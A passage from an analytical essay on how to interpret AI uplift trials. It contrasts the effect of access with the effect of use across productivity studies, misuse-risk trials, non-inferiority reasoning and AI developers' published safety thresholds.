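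These are effects of access, since tutors decided when to ask for a suggestion. The effect of use would again depend on the definition of a user. If every tutor tried the tool at least once but used it in only a quarter of sessions, the effect of use would be 4 points counting by tutor and 16 counting by session. The 16-point figure assumes that a suggestion in one session did nothing for the student in the next, which is doubtful for a tool that may teach tutors better habits.

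In one older trial, access and use appear to have had opposite effects. Nie and colleagues (2024), in *The GPT Surprise*, studied 5,831 students in a free online programming course. Some received an offer to use GPT-4 through a chat window. The offer reduced the share of students who took the exam, as well as other kinds of participation. Yet Nie and colleagues estimate that the students who adopted GPT-4 scored higher on the exam than they otherwise would have.

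The findings on exam participation and exam scores can both be true, but the first makes the second harder to establish. The offer changed who took the exam, and only those students have scores. If the offer discouraged weaker students from taking it, the remaining students in that group would have scored higher on average even if GPT-4 taught them nothing. The exclusion restriction is also in doubt. An advertisement for GPT-4 might persuade a student that learning to program is pointless, and she could leave the course without ever using it. Dividing the fall in exam participation by take-up would then count her departure as an effect of using GPT-4.

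### Randomising tasks instead of people

METR's 2025 study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomised permission to use AI separately for each task. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from their real work on projects they knew well. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

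This design compares each developer with herself, so a small number of people can yield a fairly precise result. The 19% slowdown is the effect of being allowed to use AI, because developers who could use it did not have to. If they ignored it on some of the tasks where it was allowed, and permission had no other effect, then using AI slowed them by more than 19%, since non-use dilutes a harm just as it dilutes a benefit.

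In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR reports that some developers declined to join a follow-up with newer tools because they had become reluctant to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction.

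The follow-up found that AI reduced working time by about 18% for developers from the original study and by about 4% for new recruits, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. If developers hold back tasks before random assignment, the comparison among the remaining tasks is still unbiased, but the result describes a different set of tasks. Suppose AI halves the time needed for 40 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 60. It saves 20% of her total time. If she withholds 30 of the 40 tasks where AI helps, the trial will find a saving of about 7%.

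No adjustment for take-up can correct this, because the missing tasks never entered the trial. The problem would be worse if a developer submitted a task, learned that she had to do it without AI, and then abandoned it. The tasks she finished without AI would then no longer be comparable with those she finished with it, and even the estimated effect of permission would be biased.

### Where the gap is large and where it is small

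Supervision and pay explain much of the difference in take-up between these trials. People in a misuse trial usually come to a session, receive a fixed task and earn money for their time, and they have little help besides the model. Office workers and developers have other work to do and established habits, and often nobody checks whether they have opened the new tool.

| Setting | Take-up | Effect of use, relative to effect of access |
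|---|---|---|
| Active Site laboratory sessions | 97% | 1.03 times |
| Amazon planning sessions | At least 96% | At most 1.04 times |
| Office assistant over six months | About 80% | 1.25 times |
| Coding assistants at three companies | 60–70% | 1.4–1.7 times |

The last column assumes that nobody in the comparison group used AI and that offering AI affected outcomes only through its use. Any use in the comparison group would make the effect of use a larger multiple of the effect of access. If 20% of the office workers without the assistant had used an equivalent one, the multiple would have been 1.67 instead of 1.25.

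Take-up at Active Site was almost full over eight weeks of supervised sessions, so a longer trial does not always have a wider gap between the effect of access and the effect of use. Without supervision, the gap narrows as slow adopters start using the tool and widens as others lose interest and people in the comparison group find AI elsewhere. Researchers running a long trial therefore need to report take-up in both arms for each period, because a six-month average could hide the fact that everyone tried the tool in the first week and half had abandoned it by the last.

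All the ratios in the table count any use of a model, so they leave out the loss from using it badly. That loss was large in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, even though everyone given access used the model.

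## Which effect answers which policy question

In the invented trial, offering the model raised the success rate by 12 percentage points, and using it raised the rate by 20 points among those who would use it if offered. Both numbers are correct, and the policy decision determines which one matters. It also determines the comparison group, which should have whatever people would have if the decision went the other way.

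| Decision | Effect that answers it | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model widely | Access to the product as released | People with the search engines and AI models already available |
| Judging the danger from a determined user | Sustained, skilled use | Equally determined people without the model |
| Adding safeguards | Access to the protected version | People offered the same model without the safeguards |
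| Withdrawing one model while others remain | Access to that model on top of the others | People who have only the others |
| Planning for next year's users | Access, at next year's take-up and skill | People next year who lack the model but have whatever AI is then common |

### Five decisions

A *wide release* changes what people can get, but they still choose whether to use it, so the relevant effect is that of access to the product with its ordinary interface, price and safeguards. Developers can estimate the benefits during the release itself, because companies often give a new product to some customers before others. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that these staggered releases are a cheap and neglected source of evidence. The estimate is sound if the order of release is unrelated to customers' characteristics. Catastrophic misuse is too rare to measure this way. Its risk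 also depends on the average effect of access among would-be attackers, whose take-up may be very different from the public's.

A *determined user* is assumed to use the model, so other people's non-use doesn't affect the danger she poses. Vaccaro and colleagues define harmful uplift as the advantage a model gives such a person, as opposed to the average improvement for typical users. The complier effect comes closer to that advantage than the effect of access does, but it still averages over everyone who opened the model, including people who asked it one question. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest varying the conditions that could make a model more dangerous, such as practice with it, extra software tools, more computing time and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). The comparison group needs the same time, pay and encouragement to keep trying. Otherwise, the model's estimated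 effect would include the benefits of determination.

*Safeguards* can stop people from getting answers or make the answers less useful. The effect of access reflects both, but the effect of use reflects only the second. Suppose a developer suspends half of the would-be users in the invented trial before they get any answers. The other half still gain 20 points, so the effect of access falls from 12 points to 6 while the effect of use stays at 20. If the developer instead blocks the most useful answers, so that every user gains only 10 points, the effect of access is again 6 and the effect of use is 10. The two safeguards protect equally well, but judging by the effect of use alone would suggest that the suspensions did nothing. It would be a similar mistake to drop people whose requests the model refused, because the safeguard is meant to refuse them.

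After their trial found material uplift for radiological plans, Gupta and colleagues added training examples aimed at the problem and updated the system that filters the model's content. They report that the protected model no longer exceeded their thresholds. This result supports the release decision, but it doesn't show how much the safeguards reduced uplift, since a small change can move a result from just above a threshold to just below it. Randomly assigning people to the protected or unprotected version would measure the difference directly. Such a trial should also let people switch to another model when theirs refuses, as they could outside the trial.

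*Withdrawing one model* achieves less if people can switch to another. Suppose a rival model would give the 60% who would use the withdrawn model 15 of the 20 points. If all of them switched, withdrawal would lower the average success rate by 60% of 5 points, or 3 points. If half switched and half gave up on AI, it would fall by 7.5 points. A trial that compared the model with the internet alone would predict a fall of 12 points. Contamination is a nuisance in other trials, but here it is part of what the researchers want to measure. Even a trial with the right comparison group would be imperfect, because it measures the effect of gaining a model, and people who lose one keep what they learned from it.

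Comparing each model only with its current rivals can hide a large cumulative effect. If four successive releases each add 5 points to what the previous one offered, each looks minor, but together they add 20. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this the "boiling frog" problem. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting two comparisons, one with the tools people have now and one with a fixed set of older tools.

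*Planning for next year* requires forecasting take-up, skill and the comparison group's use of AI. Suppose take-up in the invented trial rises from 60% to 80%, and practice raises the gain from using the model from 20 points to 25. Offering the model would then add 20 points if nobody in the comparison group used AI. If 30% of that group used an equally good model and gained as much from it, the measured effect would be only 12.5 points. That is almost the same as the original 12 points, even though the success rate would have risen from 28% to 36% in the group offered the model and from 16% to 23.5% in the comparison group. Anyone tracking danger over time therefore needs both success rates as well as the difference between them.

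Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its scores on standard tests, using past trials to estimate how the two are related. This would be quicker than running a new trial for every model, but it predicts the effect of changing the model and would miss any gain from people getting better at using the models they already have.

### The case for the effect of access

The case for using the intention-to-treat effect in policy begins with the claim that policy controls access. A government can permit or forbid a release, and a developer can choose whom to serve, but neither can make people use the model well. The claim holds if "access" includes the terms on which the model is offered. Developers set some of these terms when they refuse requests, suspend accounts, teach customers or redesign the interface, and an employer sets one by ordering staff to use a tool. People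 still decide how to respond to the terms, and each set of terms has its own effect.

The other premise is that people's real behaviour counts. If 40% of people would ignore a model, a forecast that assumes everyone would use it exaggerates both its benefits and its harms. An opponent can reply that behaviour in a trial counts only if the participants resemble the people the policy concerns. A student may ignore a model out of boredom or a preference for videos, which is little evidence of what someone planning an attack would do. Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers can't recruit the malicious people they care about, and that the students and professionals who stand in for them have different motives and incentives.

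This objection is correct about the estimate, but the effect of access among attackers is still what a government would want to know before a release. The government has an estimate of the effect among volunteers, and the case for access gives no reason to treat the two effects as equal. The argument is convincing for an office tool, where the people in the trial are much like the people who would get the product. For a weapon, it establishes that the effect of access is the one to estimate, but not how to estimate it.

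### The case for the effect of use

Unlike trial volunteers, attackers have a reason to avoid commercial AI services, which may keep records and report them. This weakens the case for preferring the effect of use, whose supporters argue that attackers will choose to use the tool because someone attempting a difficult crime will take whatever help is available. Attackers could avoid being reported by downloading a model and running it on their own computers, so take-up of AI could still be high, but not necessarily take-up of the model in the trial. If the downloadable model is weaker, the relevant gain is the smaller one it provides.

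*Attackers also persist.* A volunteer may give up after one poor answer, while someone with a serious purpose rephrases the question, tries another model and starts again. The difficulty is that a persistent person does better without AI too. If the would-be users in the invented trial could make several independent attempts, the model's advantage would first grow and then shrink:

| Attempts | At least one success without the model | At least one success with the model | Difference |
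|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| 3 | 49% | 78% | 30 points |
| 10 | 89% | 99% | 10 points |

Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from failure or repeat the same mistake. Each attempt also costs money and risks discovery, and the fictional attackers in three of Gupta and colleagues' four scenarios had only $7,500. On a very hard task, the advantage would keep growing for much longer. The premise is therefore a good reason to study persistent people, but not to assume that persistence increases uplift.

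The last step is to assume that attackers would gain as much as the trial's users did. Those users, the compliers, were volunteers, and many used the model lightly. But they at least tried it, which is a fair reason to start from their 20-point gain rather than the 12-point average that includes people who never opened it. A skilled attacker could gain more than 20 points, and an attacker with less support than the volunteers had might gain less.

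### The case for looking beyond both

Both effects are averages, but some people think the concern should be the most skilled user instead, because one capable person can do catastrophic harm. Suppose a model gives one user in a hundred a gain of 90 points and does nothing for anyone else. The average effect of use is 0.9 points, which no affordable trial could distinguish from zero. An arm of 77 people, as in the Active Site laboratory trial, would have a 46% chance of including no such user.

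Average effects matter in principle, because expected harm is the sum of each person's chance of causing harm multiplied by the damage they would do. But that sum has to include the rare people who could do the most damage, and a trial that recruits a hundred beginners leaves them out. The average effect over the trial's participants can therefore be small while the sum over real attackers is large.

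"Most skilled" can mean best at using AI or most knowledgeable about the subject, and the two meanings lead to different trials. An arm with an AI specialist, like Anthropic's teams, addresses skill with AI. Subject knowledge raises the question of whether uplift to experts matters more than uplift to novices.

Part of the case for experts is that they can get useful help from a model earlier, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. By the time a trial shows that novices can finish a dangerous project, people with some training may have been getting such help for a year or more. Past attacks support this concern. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had members with advanced scientific training, and the FBI concluded that a senior US biodefence researcher carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001.

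The opposing argument is that novices far outnumber experts. In a country of 300 million people with 200,000 doctorates in biology, a rate of one would-be attacker per million would produce about 300 without a doctorate and 0.2 with one. A gain of 0.01 percentage points for each novice would then add as much to the expected number of successes as a gain of 15 points for each expert. This calculation assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to intend an attack and to act on that intention, which is hard to check with so few cases. It also leaves out the possibility that an expert's attack would be far more destructive, as well as a large middle group, such as people with a first degree in biology who lack one particular skill.

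Gupta and colleagues exclude experts for a different reason. They argue that people with medium or high skill could already plan an attack, so including them would mix existing ability with help from AI and inflate the measured effect. But random assignment puts existing ability in both arms, and subtracting one arm's result from the other's removes it. If experts already succeed without the model, including them is more likely to shrink the average effect than to inflate it. Their stronger point is that many safety policies are concerned with whether a model newly enables people who weren't a threat before. That is a good reason to study novices for those policies, but trials without experts don't measure the danger from experts. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* lists both concerns: people with minimal expertise recreating known threats, and highly skilled people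 getting help with weapons.

Experts are harder to study because they are scarce and differ widely in experience. The alternating design that Zhang and colleagues used for some participants would suit experts, with each doing matched tasks with and without the model in random order.

Testing the best performance anyone can get from a model is a reasonable way to find out whether a danger is possible. The result can serve as a first warning and justify precautions before anyone has measured take-up, but developers can't use it to estimate how many more attacks would succeed. The best performance in a test may depend on equipment, money or expertise that no likely attacker has. If developers relied on this test alone and skipped the question of ordinary use, as some recommend, they might restrict a model that would help very few attackers in practice.

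### From volunteers to attackers

A government that has only the invented trial can still make a rough calculation. Suppose it thinks 95% of attackers would use the model if they had access, and none would use another AI model otherwise. If each user gained 20 points, access would add:

95% × 20 points = 19 points

The effect of access in the trial was 12 points because only 60% of the volunteers used the model. Quoting that figure for attackers would understate the danger by more than a third.

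The 19-point figure depends on several conditions. The trial's 20 points must be a valid estimate of the effect of use, which requires the exclusion restriction to hold. Attackers, including those who resemble the volunteers who ignored the model, must gain as much from using it as the compliers did. They must have similar skill, time and equipment, start from a similar success rate and face the same safeguards. They must also have no equally good alternative, and the trial's task must be a fair substitute for their whole project. The reweighting methods described earlier could adjust for some of these differences, but only if someone had measured attackers' characteristics.

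Changing one condition at a time shows how much the result depends on them:

| Assumption | Effect of access among attackers |
|---|---|
| All the conditions hold | 19 points |
| Attackers who resemble the volunteers who ignored the model (35% of all attackers) gain only 5 points | 13.8 points |
| Safeguards stop half of the attackers who try to use the model | 9.5 points |
| Everyone who would use this model could get 15 of the 20 points from a rival | 4.8 points |
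| The rest of the project succeeds only 10% of the time, with or without the model | 1.9 points |
| Better skill and more time raise each user's gain to 30 points | 28.5 points |

The numbers in these rows are invented, but most of the reasons for them also occur in real trials. Researchers often turn off the safeguards, train the participants and supply the equipment, and each of these could make a trial overstate the threat from a released model. Real attackers may also lack the patience to check an answer, or be too worried about discovery to ask a detailed question. A trial could instead understate the threat by giving people too little time or too few tools, and METR's commentary raised the possibility that trials of this kind understate capability.

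Applying the trial's result to attackers also requires an estimate of how often they would succeed without the model. The 20-point gain doubled the compliers' success rate. If attackers would succeed 2% of the time without the model, doubling that rate would bring it to 4%, while adding 20 points would bring it to 22%. The trial alone can't establish whether to carry over the difference or the ratio, so a government should calculate both and ask someone who knows the subject which is more plausible.

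The calculation also covers only the route to an attack that the researchers chose to study. Another practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. Unlike a volunteer assigned a task, an attacker can choose the route on which the model helps her most.

The 19-point estimate is therefore a better answer to the question about attackers than the 12-point one, but it relies partly on judgement. The 20-point gain comes from a trial, while the 95% take-up and the assumption that the gain carries over are judgements. A report should show the gain and the take-up separately so that readers who expect 50% take-up, or a smaller gain, can substitute their own figures.

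### When dilution is cautious

Non-use usually pulls the effect of access towards zero. Relying on that effect is therefore cautious when a company claims that its tool helps people, because the company has to show a benefit despite the people who ignored it. It is incautious when a developer claims that a model is safe because it gives little uplift, since every participant who ignores the model makes that claim easier to support.

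Medical researchers meet the same problem in non-inferiority trials. These test whether a new drug, which may be cheaper or have fewer side effects, is not much worse than an existing one. Researchers decide in advance the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept, called the margin. Suppose the old drug cures 70% of patients, the new one cures 50%, and 30% recover without treatment. If everyone takes the assigned drug, the new one is 20 points worse. If 40% of the patients in each group never take their pills, the cure rates are 54% and 42%, and the difference is only 12 points. With a margin of 15 points and a large enough trial, the new drug would fail in the first case and pass in the second.

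*Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), the original ICH E9 guideline, favours analysing essentially everyone assigned when a trial is meant to show that a drug is better, because including people who didn't take the drug tends to prevent over-optimistic results. It warns that the same analysis is generally not conservative in equivalence and non-inferiority trials. It also says that finding no significant difference between two treatments is not grounds for concluding that they are equivalent.

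Researchers who use a trial to show that a model is safe want to establish that people with the model do not do much better than people without it. Non-use, contamination, bored participants and an unsuitable task can all make the two arms look alike. A developer that hopes to release the model therefore has less reason to fix these problems than one that hopes to prove a benefit.

Dropping the non-users gives a per-protocol comparison, which can be biased in either direction. For trials meant to confirm a result, E9 recommends planning analyses both with and without the non-users, and agreement between the two gives more confidence in the result. The 2019 addendum offers a better solution, which is to choose an estimand that directly addresses the events that make the groups look alike. In an uplift trial, that could be the complier effect, or the effect if everyone given access used the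 model and nobody in the comparison group used AI. Estimating either one requires assumptions that estimating the effect of access does not, so a safety claim should rest on more than one of these effects.

Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the effect of concern, and equivalence tests in place of claims of "no significant difference". An equivalence test supports a claim of safety only if the data rule out effects beyond limits chosen in advance. These recommendations address small samples, but not dilution by participants who don't use the model. If using a model adds 20 points and 10% of participants use it, a very large trial could show with great confidence that the effect of access is close to 2 points. Researchers would have to apply the test to the effect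 of use to draw conclusions about a determined user.

Gupta and colleagues designed their decision rule for a different purpose. It requires a significant result in both of their comparisons and uses the Bonferroni correction, which makes significance harder to reach when there are many tests. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this correction can hide real risks. The rule makes a finding of danger, like the one for radiological plans, more credible. The trial found no material uplift for biological plans, but this means only that the evidence of danger was not strong enough to satisfy the rule, which is weaker than evidence of safety.

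Drug regulators also require evidence that a non-inferiority trial was able to tell an effective drug from an ineffective one, a property called assay sensitivity. Uplift trials could borrow this requirement by adding a third arm that gets help from a human expert instead of an AI model. If neither the expert arm nor the AI arm did better than the internet-only arm, the task or the participants' effort would be a more likely explanation than a harmless model.

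### What the developers' thresholds measure

AI developers have written down the levels of danger at which they will take stronger precautions. These levels are mostly defined by what a model can help someone do, rather than by what happened to a group of people who were offered access to it.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated |
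| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | A well-resourced team | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, "High" biological and chemical capability | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" biological and chemical capability | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Not stated |
| Google, weapons of mass destruction | People with low to medium resources | No generative AI |

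Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its first threshold at systems with "the ability to significantly help" people make and deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. This is a capability to change what a person achieves. The threshold for novel weapons concerns a model that can replace one of the few specialists a team would otherwise have to recruit. A literal test of this second threshold would compare skilled teams that have the new model with similar teams that have a model from 2023. Comparing beginners with and without AI would not test it.

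Anthropic uses different language for models that cross the first threshold. A developer should then argue convincingly that the model will not greatly raise the chance of an individual or small team causing a catastrophe, whether through "their usage of product surfaces" or by stealing the model. Despite the word "usage", this quantity is close to the effect of access among would-be attackers, because it depends on how many would use the model, how much it would help them and how well the safeguards work, though it also includes people who steal the model. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version of the policy by the research organisation GovAI, this is a recommendation for the industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic does promise to keep its existing protections in place.

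OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses language closer to that of trials. A model reaches the "High" level if it can provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, which requires a comparison with what they could do otherwise. But OpenAI does not require a trial with novices to show this. Instead, it tries to approximate the most an attacker could get from the model by testing a version that rarely refuses, with the strongest settings and the best available tools. It treats the result as a lower bound, because people may find better methods later. It may also collect other kinds of evidence, including laboratory studies with people. The framework therefore measures the potential effect of skilled use and does not account for people who have access to the model but don't use it. OpenAI (2026) still describes the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious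 risks.

A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold without human involvement. In cybersecurity, for example, a model with suitable tools qualifies if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems on its own. Testing the model alone is enough to assess this, so neither the effect of access nor the effect of use is relevant. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. The "cannot rule out" standard puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety, as a non-inferiority trial does.

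Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its threshold as "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on how many people would use the model and how often they would succeed, so this definition is the closest of the three to an effect of access. In practice, Google first tests what the model can do and considers access only afterwards, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may then consider how widely it plans to release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar ones, and whether other public models are as capable and less protected.

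One of Google's thresholds depends on observed use. A model reaches the first level for AI research if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" to a substantial degree. Google says it does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into such research than it does, so its own experience is good evidence of what the model can do. Google has no such experience with weapons, and others may try much harder than its testers to get dangerous help.

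The fixed baselines in these documents make the thresholds unsuitable for deciding whether to withdraw one model. A model that is no more capable than its competitors could exceed a threshold set against the tools of 2021, but withdrawing it would change little. According to Gupta and colleagues, Meta's framework instead includes existing AI in the baseline, which suits that decision but allows the boiling-frog problem. The other developers deal with competitors separately. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also say so publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic says it will acknowledge a serious absolute risk even when its own contribution is small. It also requires approval from its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust if a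 comparison with other developers plays a major role in the decision to proceed.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, combines all three ideas. It describes the risk from weapons partly as lowering the barriers for malicious people, which is a change in what people can achieve. It asks developers to define risk levels in terms of model capabilities, and lists human uplift studies among the methods they may use to assess risk. For misuse risks, evaluators should be as skilled at getting help from the model as realistic attackers could be. A trial in which many volunteers ignored the model or used it badly would not meet that standard on its own, however precisely it measured the effect of access.
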